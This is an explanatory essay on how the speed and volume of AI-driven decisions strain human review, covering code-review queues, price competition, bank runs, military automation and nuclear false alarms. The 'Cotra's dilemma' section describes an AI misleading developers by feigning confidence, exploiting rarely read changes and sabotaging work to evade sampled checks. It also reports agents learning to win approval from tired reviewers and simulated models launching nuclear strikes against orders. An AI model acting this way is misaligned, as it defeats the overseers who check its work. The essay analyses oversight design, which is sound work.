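*How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) tested language models that give instructions to a humanoid robot. Cloud-based models typically took about four to six seconds to respond to a command, but one safety test allowed half a second. The paper recommends leaving urgent safety reactions to fixed programs on the robot.

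Ordinary software also has very short response windows, but the stakes are often low. *Why Are GUI Agents Correct but Late?* (2026) lists 19 documented windows in existing systems. Those of about a second or less include double-clicking and parrying a blow in a video game. A regulated handover from a self-driving system to its driver allows ten seconds or more. The list isn't a random sample, so it doesn't show how common each kind of window is.

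However, a decision that a person can make in time can still leave no time for someone else to review it. Drivers and paramedics make such decisions every day without prior approval. If a computer is driving, a passenger can't approve each turn of the wheel either. Automation could therefore take over many decisions that nobody can review individually, even if very few of them must be made faster than a person can manage.

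The claim that speed is irrelevant in most areas is also less reassuring when decisions are weighted by possible harm. Excluding nuclear war, latency-bound decisions account for 20% of the deaths in the estimate, mostly on the roads. Including it raises the share to 80%, but Narayanan and Kapoor exclude nuclear decisions along with the rest of military AI.

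## How growing volume turns review into a queue

Most consequential decisions can wait long enough for a person to check them if that person is free. But a decision due in three days can still be late if it spends those days waiting behind other cases. AI agents make such delays more likely because they can produce work much faster than people can read it.

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, shows how quickly such delays grow. Suppose a reviewer can check m cases an hour and a cases arrive each hour. In the simplest model, the average time from a case's arrival to the end of its review is:

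average time = 1/(m − a)

If a review takes six minutes on average, m is 10. The table also shows what happens if a second, equally fast reviewer shares the queue.

| Cases arriving per hour | One reviewer | Two reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 9 | 1 hour | 8 minutes |
| 9.9 | 10 hours | 8 minutes |
| 11 | Grows without end | 9 minutes |

In the model, cases arrive independently at a steady average rate, review times vary randomly (following an exponential distribution), and reviewers take cases in order. Nobody withdraws a case or skips a check. The results are long-run averages, and a real queue would take many weeks to build up to ten hours. If cases arrived exactly evenly and every review took exactly six minutes, there would be no queue at 9.9 an hour. But if agents delivered a night's work all at once, the waits could be longer than in the model.

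The table gives times in working hours. At 9.9 arrivals an hour, about 9% of cases take more than 24 working hours, or three working days. None of these decisions is latency-bound, since the review itself takes six minutes.

A reviewer who handles one urgent case twice as fast saves three minutes out of ten hours. To shorten the queue, the reviewer has to be faster on every case, and the easiest way to do that is to look less carefully. By Lijo's search formula, if an error takes five minutes to find on average, a six-minute review catches 70% of errors and a three-minute review only 45%. Even then, the queue returns once the number of cases doubles. A lasting fix has to add review capacity as volume grows or select fewer cases for review.

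### What happened to code review

Programmers usually submit a change to shared code as a pull request, which a colleague reads before merging it into the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief set a goal, in June 2025, of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the company had roughly reached the goal. Total pull requests had grown to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

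In the simple model, doubling the load on a busy reviewer would make the queue grow without end. The company avoided this by having people review a smaller share of pull requests, down from 89% to 68%. The share that received a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%, and AI reviewers came to cover about 84%.

Delays rose and then fell. At the peak in 2025, one pull request in ten took more than about 66 hours from the first saved change to merging. For pull requests that received a written human comment, that threshold rose from 63 hours to 114, and was still about 73 in 2026. The overall figure improved because more work bypassed careful review. Careful review itself was still slower than before, which is not visible in the company's average speed.

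Meta is under similar pressure. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that changes per developer rose 51% in a year while the amount of code in each change roughly doubled. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting. Larger changes usually take longer to read, so m falls while a rises.

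Public projects show less sign of a backlog. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds a negligible overall difference in how long agents' and people's pull requests take to merge. But *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) finds that agents' pull requests are less likely to receive any review, though the gap is narrowing. Merge times can therefore be similar even when the amount of review differs.

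It is very uncertain how much damage the thinner review has done. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes did not rise. That is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but this measure would miss faults that programmers repaired in other ways or had not yet found. Two vendors' estimates of the rise in incidents per pull request differ tenfold. Faros, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, reports a rise of 242.7% in its *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026), while Cortex's *AI is making engineering faster but not better* reports 23.5%. The Faros report compares periods of low and high AI use within teams, so other changes over the same time could explain part of its result.

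### Approving without reading

Reviewers are tempted to skim when queues are long, and users of coding agents often skip approval. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission requests switched off. About 62% of users had at some point either switched them off or told the program to stop asking about commands.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi, distinguishes two ways review can deteriorate. One is approval fatigue, where people who face repeated requests stop paying close attention to them. The other is skill loss, where people who mostly approve a machine's work get less practice at doing that work and may gradually become worse at spotting its mistakes. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983, noting that automation leaves operators least prepared for the rare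 failures when they are most needed.

The evidence for fatigue is stronger than the evidence for skill loss. In Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code, testers stopped far fewer dangerous commands late in a session than early on, and they are unlikely to have lost their programming skills in that time. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi draw on decades of automation research to argue for skill loss, but much of their evidence about AI comes from early studies and users' own accounts. One study found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but that does not show that they would review code badly.

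They go further than this evidence, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer" and that developers should give reviewers' mental needs the same priority as an agent's abilities. They also warn that if companies train agents on users' approvals, the agents may learn to produce plans that tired people accept. This is plausible, but they present it as a possibility rather than a measured effect.

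Some of their remedies, such as breaks, rotation between tasks and regular practice without AI, would lengthen the queue. A reviewer who can check ten cases an hour and receives nine has little time for them. Spending a tenth of the day on practice would reduce capacity to nine cases an hour, and the queue would then grow without end. An employer that wants alert and skilled reviewers therefore has to hire more of them or send each one fewer cases.

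### Choosing which cases to check

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much human review an AI system needs if cases below a chosen level of confidence would go to a person. The study gave 16 systems 750 questions about medical records, such as whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, and each system stated its confidence in its answers. Without review, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 was right 72.5% of the time. To qualify as at least 76% reliable, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed it for 29.6%, because Sonnet 5's confidence predicted its mistakes better.

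That difference greatly affects how long cases spend in a queue. If 25 cases arrived each hour and one reviewer could check ten, GPT-5.4 would send the reviewer 9.8 an hour, and each would take an average of five hours, including the wait. Sonnet 5 would send 7.4 an hour, and each would take an average of 23 minutes.

Chatrath and colleagues assumed that a reviewer would be right 90% of the time, rather than having people review the cases. They also required a statistical safety margin, so the estimated reliability with review was well above the target, at 82.8% for GPT-5.4 and 85.6% for Sonnet 5. Reaching 85.6% by reviewing cases at random would have meant checking about three-quarters of them, so choosing which cases to review saved more than half of the work. It saved very little at a higher target of 85%, where every system needed people to review more than 90% of cases.

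Meta decides which code changes need human review by their risk instead of by the AI's stated confidence. A model estimates how likely each change is to cause an incident, and an AI reviewer examines the code. Changes that pass these and other checks can go ahead without human review, and more than 331,000 had done so by May 2026. These changes caused incidents at a fiftieth of the rate of other changes, but Meta had chosen them for being safe, so the comparison doesn't show that automatic review is better than human review.

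In an example from Adams and colleagues, the risk model might catch 60% of the changes that would cause incidents by flagging 10% of all changes. Reviewers who read only the flagged changes would see six times as many dangerous ones as they would in a random 10%. But they would never see the other 40% of dangerous changes, and they would still miss some faults in the changes they did read.

Random sampling finds fewer errors than risk-based selection for the same effort, but it also covers cases that the risk model wrongly rates as safe. It is better at revealing a recurring fault than at stopping a single catastrophe. Suppose people check 5% of cases and notice half of the errors in them. If a system makes the same mistake 100 times, they have a 92% chance of noticing it at least once. If it makes one disastrous mistake, the chance is only 2.5%.

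Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also suggest planting known errors to test whether reviewers are still paying attention. This directly measures how many of these errors they catch, but each planted case takes as long to review as a real one. If a reviewer receives nine cases an hour, adding one planted case for every ten real ones raises the load to 9.9 an hour.

### Automated checks and extra reviewers

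Automated checks can find many mistakes before a person reviews the code. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,000 changes to public software, each with a bug that people later confirmed. The best reviewer found 71.9% of the bugs, compared with 47.7% for the best model five months earlier. It also found 64.2% of the bugs that people discovered only after merging the change, so it could catch many that human review misses.

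AI reviewers did much worse on one large company's private code, where finding a bug more often required knowledge of the rest of the project. They were also weaker on large and complicated changes, the ones a tired person is most likely to skim. Better instructions improved performance by up to 5.8% and increased computing cost by about 10%. Using several agents together improved performance by 4.7% but cost more than five times as much.

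AI that finds bugs doesn't necessarily save the reviewer time, because someone has to read its comments and discard the wrong ones. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which AI-written reviews didn't save expert developers time or help them find more serious problems.

An automated check can also attract more work. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) studied public projects that adopted GitHub's AI reviewer. After adoption, the people in charge of merging handled about 10% more pull requests than they otherwise would have. Pull requests from people were merged slightly faster, while those from automated accounts took longer. If a reviewer can check ten cases an hour and already receives nine, 10% more work raises the average time from a case's arrival to the end of its review from one hour to ten, unless the tool also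 makes each review quicker.

Removing one check can move the queue elsewhere. Claude Code's automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, far more than people did. Anthropic reports that business customers who use the check produce about 25% more pull requests, which may then wait for a colleague to read them.

The most direct remedy is to hire reviewers. Suppose that each case loses 2 pounds for every hour it waits and a reviewer costs 40 pounds an hour. With one reviewer and 9.9 arrivals an hour, delay costs almost 200 pounds an hour, and a second reviewer would remove nearly all of that. At five arrivals an hour, delay costs only 2 pounds an hour, so a second reviewer would cost more than they saved. Hiring pays once arrivals exceed about 9.5 an hour. Both reviewers would then be idle about half the time. That idle time keeps the queue short, though a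 manager might see it as inefficiency.

This assumes that the employer can find a second reviewer who is just as good. The company that He and colleagues studied had 50% more reviewers and still could not keep up. Replacing someone who knows an old program well may take years, and experienced programmers who review more have less time to write code.

### Cotra's dilemma

AI companies face a harder version of this problem when they use AI to do safety research. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ajeya Cotra, who led Open Philanthropy's grants for technical AI safety in 2024, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan to give AI systems a growing part in their safety work. Checking everything would slow progress, but staff who don't check everything may "hand the AIs the power to take over".

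Checking only some of the work can solve this problem if the mistakes are honest. But an AI that wanted to mislead its developers could state high confidence in its worst work, which would defeat the selection method that Chatrath and colleagues tested. It could also learn which kinds of change people seldom read. Random checks are harder to evade, but a single sabotaged result that they miss could do lasting damage.

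Cotra thinks the crucial step is to combine several techniques until people can reasonably rely on what the AI produces. Some techniques would make the AI's aims safer or show what is happening inside it, and others would limit the harm it could do even with bad aims. Meanwhile, a company could have people check every change to the systems that monitor its AI and only a sample of routine experiments. That would keep the queue short, as long as the company could tell in advance which changes were dangerous.

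## Whether fast rivals shorten everyone's time to decide

Tempo contagion occurs when an actor has less time to decide because its rivals have automated. It differs from the effect of a growing queue, which slows an organisation's own review. If tempo contagion is common, people could lose control of decisions they now have ample time to review.

Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road. Each manager checks the other's price on the way to work and sets a price for the day. Then one station installs software that changes its price every hour. The price the other manager saw at eight may be out of date by nine, and that manager may lose drivers to the rival until the next morning. To keep them, the manager has to check more often and may end up buying software too.

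If a rival changes its price n times a day at random moments, the chance that the price is still the same after t days is:

chance = e^(−n·t)

If the rival changes its price four or five times a day, a manager who takes an hour to respond has about an 83% chance of responding to the current price. At 22 changes a day, that chance falls to 40%, but a manager who takes ten minutes still has an 86% chance.

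Out-of-date information shortens a decision window only if acting on it leads to worse results. A fast rival therefore shortens others' time to decide only if the rivals affect each other directly, as fuel stations on the same road do. Being first must also bring a reward, which it won't if drivers never compare prices. The effect stops if something slower holds up the result, such as a physical process, a legal waiting period or a customer who takes a week to choose.

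### Petrol stations

German petrol stations have to report price changes in real time to a government unit, which passes them on to apps, so stations can easily watch their rivals' prices. According to the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, stations changed their prices four or five times a day in 2014 and 18 times a day on average in early 2024. The German federal government's *Fuel tax and petrol station regulations* puts the average at up to 22 a day before the rules changed in April 2026. Drivers, too, had less time to decide, and the Bundeskartellamt found that they had become less likely to fill up while prices were low.

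Pricing software that learns from past results became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied its effects in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. They didn't know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for abrupt changes in behaviour, such as how often a station changed its prices and how quickly it responded to rivals. About 20% of stations fitted this pattern, according to Clark and Ershov's (2023) summary of the study, which has the same title.

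The software raised margins by roughly 15%, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted it, and then by almost 40%. Those stations became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. A station that cuts its price gains customers only until its rivals respond, so it has little reason to cut if they respond quickly.

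Automation therefore seems to have hurt drivers more than it hurt slow stations. In an earlier draft, Assad and colleagues (2021) found no change in average margins where only one of two stations had adopted the software. But a gain at the fast station could have offset a loss at the slow one, and average margins don't show how much fuel each sold. The research also doesn't test whether stations bought the software because a neighbour had. The growing number of price changes fits tempo contagion, but it would also have grown if each brand had installed software at its own stations regardless of what its rivals did.

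The German government has since reversed much of the increase. Since 1 April 2026, stations have been allowed to raise prices only once a day, at noon, but can still cut them at any time. They now make six or seven changes a day, according to a first government evaluation reported in Autohaus' *12-Uhr-Regel*. Tageblatt's *Hunderte Tankstellen wegen Preisverstößen bestraft* (2026) reported in July that authorities had penalised hundreds of stations for breaking the rule.

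Slower price changes did not make petrol cheaper. *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins* (2026), an early study from the research institute ZEW, estimates that the rule raised margins on petrol by 5 to 6 cents a litre, and finds no significant effect on diesel. One possible reason for the higher petrol margins is that stations cut prices more cautiously, because a station that cuts too far in the afternoon now can't raise its price again until noon the next day.

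### Online shops that stayed slow

Some firms have little reason to catch up with a faster rival. For *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2023) recorded the prices of allergy medicines at five large American online retailers every hour from April 2018 to October 2019. Two retailers could change prices within the hour, one changed them once a day, and two changed them once a week, early on Sunday morning.

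The fast retailers reacted to the slow ones. In the three days after a weekly retailer changed a price, the fastest retailer changed its price for the same product 13% more often than usual, and the other fast retailer did so 34% more often. But Brown and MacKay report no sign that the weekly retailers sped up in return. The weekly retailers charged about 30% more than the fastest retailer for the same products, and large price gaps remained in the last three months of the data.

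Brown and MacKay explain with a model why a slow firm might prefer to stay slow. Suppose two firms have no production costs, and each sells one unit plus the difference between its rival's price and its own. If firm 1 charges p₁, firm 2 earns most by charging (1 + p₁)/2. If both set prices at the same time, each charges 1 and earns 1. If firm 2 can respond instantly, firm 1 knows that any price cut will bring a cut from firm 2, so it chooses the price that maximises:

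p₁ × (1 − p₁ + (1 + p₁)/2)

The best price is 1.5, and firm 2 responds with 1.25.

| Speed | Firm 1's price | Firm 2's price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms equally fast | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Firm 2 can respond halfway through the period | 1.20 | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.21 |
| Firm 2 can respond instantly | 1.50 | 1.25 | 1.13 | 1.56 |

Firm 1 earns less than its fast rival, but if it bought the same software, prices would return to 1 and its profit would fall. Customers pay higher prices because one firm is slower. When Brown and MacKay fitted a similar model to the five retailers, they estimated that differences in pricing technology raised average prices by 5%.

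The fast firm may also want its rival to stay slow. Brown and MacKay (2025) show in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* that a faster firm that sticks to a fixed pricing rule can push a rival into charging more by threatening to undercut it quickly. Customers can end up worse off than if the two firms had openly colluded. But these models leave out other advantages of speed, such as adjusting prices when demand changes, which could persuade slow firms to upgrade anyway.

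Over a longer period, many American retailers did start changing prices more often. In *More Amazon Effects*, Cavallo (2018) studied large chains that sell both online and in shops. Their prices lasted an average of 6.48 months in 2008–10 and 3.65 months in 2014–17 (excluding temporary sales). For electronics and recreational goods, the figure fell from 13.1 months to 5.5. Food prices lasted 6.4 months in both periods, and people bought very little food online. At Walmart, prices lasted about 20% less time on products that Amazon also sold than on other products.

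Competition with Amazon probably caused some of this change, although products that are easy to find on Amazon may also differ in other ways that affect how often their prices change. But even the faster retailers had time for human review. If a rival's price lasts 3.65 months on average, there is about a 99% chance that it won't change during a one-day review. The number of prices to review is a bigger obstacle. The fastest retailer in Brown and MacKay's data made roughly 240 price changes a day for allergy medicines alone.

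### Ten-second payments and a one-day bank run

In European payments, legislators shortened the time to decide. Banks in the euro area have had to accept instant transfers since January 2025 and offer them since October 2025. The money must reach the recipient within ten seconds at any time of day, which is too fast for an employee to examine a suspicious transfer first, so software has to decide whether to let it through.

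The law moves some checks outside those ten seconds. Banks check their customers against EU sanctions lists at least once a day, so they don't have to repeat that check for every instant transfer. They also check whether the recipient's name matches the account before the customer confirms the payment and the ten seconds start, so a customer who sees a mismatch can take as long as necessary to decide. Britain has had near-instant transfers since 2008, but since October 2024 its banks have been able to delay a payment for up to 72 more hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. A country can therefore keep most payments fast while giving investigators days to examine suspicious ones.

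The run on Silicon Valley Bank, an American bank that served technology companies, met every condition for tempo contagion. On 9 March 2023, depositors withdrew $42 billion, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next day. Together, these withdrawals would have been about 80% of its deposits. Before Washington Mutual failed in 2008, depositors took ten days to withdraw about $17 billion.

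Each withdrawal left less cash for other depositors, and government insurance did not cover most of the money, so withdrawing first seemed much safer. Depositors could also move money from a phone in minutes. The bank was slower because it had not arranged in advance to borrow enough from the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, and could not move the necessary securities in time. Regulators closed it on 10 March.

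People made these decisions, many of them after hearing warnings from investors and other founders. A very fast run was possible without AI, although software that moved a company's cash automatically could make one even faster. The bank's large bond losses gave depositors good reason to worry, so speed was not the only cause of its failure.

On Sunday 12 March, authorities removed the advantage of withdrawing first by guaranteeing all deposits at Silicon Valley Bank and at Signature Bank, which had lost a fifth of its deposits within hours on Friday. Depositors who had waited could get all their money on Monday. The weekend gave officials two days to act while the systems for large bank transfers were closed.

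### Flash war

The military analyst Paul Scharre has warned of a "flash war", by analogy with the flash crash of May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Suppose two navies patrol close together during a crisis, and each has let its drones return fire automatically. One drone malfunctions and shoots. The other side's drones shoot back within a second, nearby ships treat this as an attack, and commanders learn of the battle only after dozens of exchanges.

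Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer made a similar argument in 2017, suggesting that such an exchange might start because a sensor mistook sunlight glinting off an object for a rocket's flame. The political scientist Michael Horowitz has added that a country that fears losing quickly may feel pressure to strike first or delegate more to machines. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, also expect military leaders to replace human operators with faster AI. Here they apply the argument of *Gradual Disempowerment* to war and add no new evidence that replacement is happening.

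Automation could also deter an enemy. Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* retells Horowitz's thought experiment about the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, in which American ships automatically fire on any Soviet ship that crosses the blockade. Soviet leaders would then know that crossing meant war, but only if they believed the ships were automatic. The fast online seller makes a similar threat, because its rivals know it will match a price cut. But rival shops can test each other's reactions every week at little cost, while the Soviet Union could have tested the blockade only by risking war.

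Wargames show that such escalation is possible. In a RAND Corporation game published in 2020, the speed of autonomous systems contributed to escalation that the players had not intended. A single game can show how a war might start but not how likely that is. Fujimoto and Benz also describe simulations in which language models made decisions for imaginary countries. In one study, all five models escalated conflicts, sometimes suddenly, and in a later study of 12 models, some launched nuclear strikes against orders. These simulations tested the models' choices rather than the effects of speed, and a model that decided slowly could be just as dangerous.

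No known war has started this way. After gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir in April 2025, India took 15 days to strike Pakistan. The two countries then exchanged missile and drone attacks for four days before agreeing to a ceasefire. The fighting was fast, but political leaders had time to decide whether to start and stop it. In Ukraine, both sides use drones that can steer themselves towards a target, largely because jamming cuts the link to the operator. Jamming would give them a reason to automate even if speed didn't matter.

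This record is only modestly reassuring, because large autonomous forces have rarely faced each other in a crisis. Governments at least share an interest in avoiding an accidental war. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that each country should want its adversaries to keep people in control of their weapons, which gives rivals something to negotiate about.

### Agents that buy, bargain and apply for jobs

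Job applications are the clearest example of both sides using AI. The New York Times reported in June 2025 that applications through LinkedIn had risen by more than 45% in a year, to about 11,000 a minute, as applicants used AI to write and send them. Employers responded with software that screens and even interviews applicants. But they did so mainly because they had too many applications to read. An application that arrives on Monday is usually still useful on Friday, although applying early helps if an employer stops reading after the first few hundred.

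Software that shops for people could create a stronger reward for speed. In 2025, Microsoft researchers built a simulated market called Magentic Marketplace, in which AI agents bought from other AI agents. The buyers tended to accept the first offer they received, which made responding quickly 10 to 30 times as valuable as making a better offer. A seller in such a market could not wait for a person to approve each quote. But the buyers had no need to hurry, so their developers could remove this pressure by having each agent collect several offers before choosing.

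Sellers may also shut buying agents out. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity to stop its agent from shopping on Amazon's site for customers. There is still little evidence from real markets on whether sellers facing fast buying agents give up human approval, and the simulation can't answer that question.

### Where the slow step held

AI can draft a lawsuit in minutes, but a defendant in an American federal court still normally has 21 days to answer it. More lawsuits may even slow the courts by lengthening the queue for a judge. Construction has physical limits. Builders commonly test concrete 28 days after pouring it, however quickly the contractor prepared the bid.

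Competition can remove idle time from a process, but some steps take a minimum amount of time however fast rivals move. In 2020, several companies raced to develop a Covid-19 vaccine. Pfizer and BioNTech began their main trial in late July and announced final results in November, far sooner than usual, partly because they overlapped stages that companies normally complete one after another. They still had to wait until enough of their roughly 43,000 volunteers fell ill to show whether the vaccine worked. The American regulator also required at least two months of safety data after the last dose for half the participants.

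The law also sets a minimum decision time in company takeovers. Congress began regulating offers to buy shares directly from a company's shareholders in 1968, after bidders had used short deadlines to rush shareholders into selling. Such an offer for an American company must now stay open for at least 20 business days. The board therefore has time to meet, take advice and look for a better offer, however fast the bidder's software is.

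Governments can suspend protections such as shareholder votes in an emergency. When depositors were leaving Credit Suisse in March 2023, UBS agreed to buy it over a weekend, and the Swiss government let the deal go ahead without a vote by either bank's shareholders. The decision would normally have taken months, but the bank run could have finished within days.

### Which conditions predict spread

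| Case | Reward for being first | Slower step | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| German petrol stations | Customers, until rivals respond | None until the noon rule | Price changes became at least four times as frequent |
| Weekly online retailers | Probably none from matching a fast rival | Their own weekly schedule | No sign that they sped up |
| Silicon Valley Bank's depositors | Large, until the guarantee | None on a weekday | Most tried to leave within two days |
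| Job applications | Usually small | Interviews and final choice | Both sides automated, mainly because of volume |
| Covid-19 vaccines | Large | Infections and safety follow-up | Idle time fell, but the minimum remained |
| American takeover bids | Large | 20 business days by law | Shareholders kept their time to decide |

Rivals affect one another in all these cases, so direct interaction can't be enough to spread a fast tempo. Tempo seems most likely to spread where being first brings a large reward and no slower step limits the pace. These cases are well-known examples rather than a random sample, so they can't show how common those conditions are.

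A slow step in a process protects time for human review only if the step is hard to remove. AI can't make concrete harden sooner, and a company can't shorten a legal waiting period by itself. But many decisions are slow only because people take time to read, draft and reply. This delay disappears when the other side automates, as it did when employers began screening applications with software. If moving first also brings an advantage, fields that rely on this delay are therefore more exposed to pressure to match faster rivals than their current speed suggests.

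## What human deliberation time does against false alarms

Pressure to act quickly is especially dangerous when a warning may be a false alarm. Suppose a country's sensors detect every real missile attack, an attack comes on one day in 100,000, and a false alarm comes on one day in 1,000. False alarms are 100 times as common as attacks, so only about 1% of alarms are real.

Suppose an officer then has time to consult a second sensor, which gives the wrong answer 1% of the time. If it also reports an attack, the chance that the attack is real rises to about 50%, and a third sensor reporting an attack raises it to about 99%. If the second sensor reports no attack, the chance falls to about one in 10,000. An officer therefore needs at least two good checks to be confident that an attack is real, although one is usually enough to dismiss a false alarm.

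These figures assume that the sensors fail independently. If whatever caused the alarm also sets off the second sensor half the time, that sensor's agreement raises the chance of a real attack from 1% to only 2%. A sensor that can't yet detect the missiles doesn't help. Extra minutes therefore help mainly when they provide information that the first alarm didn't contain.

### American alarms in 1979 and 1980

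American officers evaluated possible attacks in conference calls at three levels. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report to the US Senate, counted 78 calls at the lowest level in 1979 about detections of possible threats to North America. Over 21 months in 1979 and 1980, four alarms, or about one every five months, reached the second level, which brings in senior commanders. None reached the third, which brings in the president. If real attacks were as rare as in the example above, a second-level alarm would be real about 0.15% of the time, and two confirming checks would raise that to about 94%.

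One of the four came on 3 October 1979, when a radar on the West Coast reported "with high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile towards the sea off Oregon. William Odom, an aide to national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, was on the call and wrote in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979) that it was chilling to wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes. No second radar confirmed the track, so the duty officer did not take the alarm higher. The radar had picked up an old rocket body falling from orbit.

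The missiles detected in March 1980 were real, but Soviet forces had launched them for training. Early tracking of one missile suggested it might land anywhere in an area that included Alaska and the tip of Oregon. The threat assessment conference call ended after five minutes, when officers knew the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet far east (Odom, 1980, *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*). Waiting helped because tracking a missile for longer gives a better prediction of where it will land.

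The alarm of 9 November 1979 looked much worse, because screens at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a mass raid. In a report that Odom (1979) forwarded in *NORAD False Alarm*, Defence Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that a test scenario had got into the live warning system. Officers noticed anomalies within a minute and ruled out an attack in less than six. The display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, but the radars had detected no missiles and the satellites no launches. Command posts received some sensor data directly, so the fault in NORAD's computers couldn't corrupt that data.

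Other accounts differ. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes instead of six. Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert, while Brown reported no increased alert for any nuclear forces. Brown had an interest in reassuring the president, but he was in a good position to know. Ten fighters and the president's emergency command plane did take off, though the president was not aboard, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

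The Archive also quotes the best-known story from these years, which Robert Gates, who later became defence secretary, heard from Brzezinski. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski knew the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call the president, Odom rang again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The Archive dates the call to November 1979 and Kimball to 3 June 1980. The June alarm began at about 2:26 a.m. in Washington, which supports Kimball's date.

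That night, the display at the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers, showed two submarine-launched missiles and then 200. Within two minutes, SAC ordered crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The Pentagon's display later showed 220 missiles that had supposedly landed. *False Missile Alert* (US Department of Defense, 1980), Brown's memo to Carter, explains that the sensors showed nothing, so duty officers suspected a false alarm from the start. A faulty chip was putting the digit 2 at random into messages that should have contained only zeros. NORAD's screens stayed clear because they got their data by another route.

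It still took 33 minutes to end the alert. Podvig (2023), in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, reconstructs the timeline from declassified records and finds no good reason for the delay. The Pentagon's duty officer raised the alarm to the second level 21 minutes after NORAD, by one account, had first given the all-clear. Hart and Goldwater say the officer did this to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the higher level had its own checklist, and the Pacific forces' airborne command post took off as a result.

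Three days later, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault, the false missiles appeared again and SAC again sent its crews to their aircraft. SAC's alert lasted 17 minutes, although NORAD had dismissed the warning within about four. Podvig concludes that having a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything", because people follow procedures others wrote on the assumption that an attack may come at any minute. SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers on any indication of attack. Afterwards, under most conditions, the officer had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data before alerting them.

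Officials disagreed about how dangerous the false alarms were. Hart and Goldwater insisted that the country had not been close to nuclear war, because starting engines is reversible and war would have required many more steps. GAO, Congress's auditor, told a committee in 1985 that forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The 46-cent chip eventually led to more than $16 million in fixes.

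### Petrov and the Norwegian rocket

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite-warning centre near Moscow received a report of a missile launch from the United States, followed by four more. The computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had 10 minutes to judge whether it was real, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018). Chatham House, a British think tank, puts the time available for checks at eight to 15 minutes.

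Petrov's checks gave him little independent information. Chatham House reports that readings from other satellites in the same system matched the warning and that bad weather prevented visual confirmation. Radar operators told him they had seen no missiles, but according to Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, Soviet radars gave at most 15 minutes' warning of an attack, compared with perhaps 30 for the satellites. So even if the missiles had been real, the radars would have detected nothing for roughly the first 15 minutes.

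Petrov relied more on what he knew about war and computers. He expected an American attack to be massive, not to start with five missiles. He also told the BBC (*Stanislav Petrov*, 2013) that he found it suspicious how cleanly the warning had passed nearly 30 levels of checks. He reported a malfunction to army headquarters, though he later put the odds that the alarm was real at 50-50, and he wasn't sure it was false until 23 minutes later. Forden and colleagues think high clouds had reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensors.

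Petrov's report mattered, but it probably wasn't the only thing that kept the alarm from leading to nuclear war. The BBC writes that a retaliatory strike would have been almost certain if he had confirmed the attack. But several levels of command stood above him, and the General Staff may have received the alerts automatically. Chatham House says that a confirmed warning could have led to a preliminary command, which would have made a launch order possible but would not have ordered a launch. In an interview quoted in Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020), Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russia's nuclear forces, says that the standard Soviet and Russian procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions on their own territory.

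On 25 January 1995, Russian radars detected a rocket that scientists had launched from Norway to study the northern lights. Forden and colleagues show that its speed, altitude and discarded parts resembled those of an American Trident missile. The rocket was flying away from Russia, but a single Trident on that path could have exploded high up and blinded the radars before a larger attack. If Tridents had followed from the Atlantic, they could have destroyed Moscow less than ten minutes after the radars first detected them.

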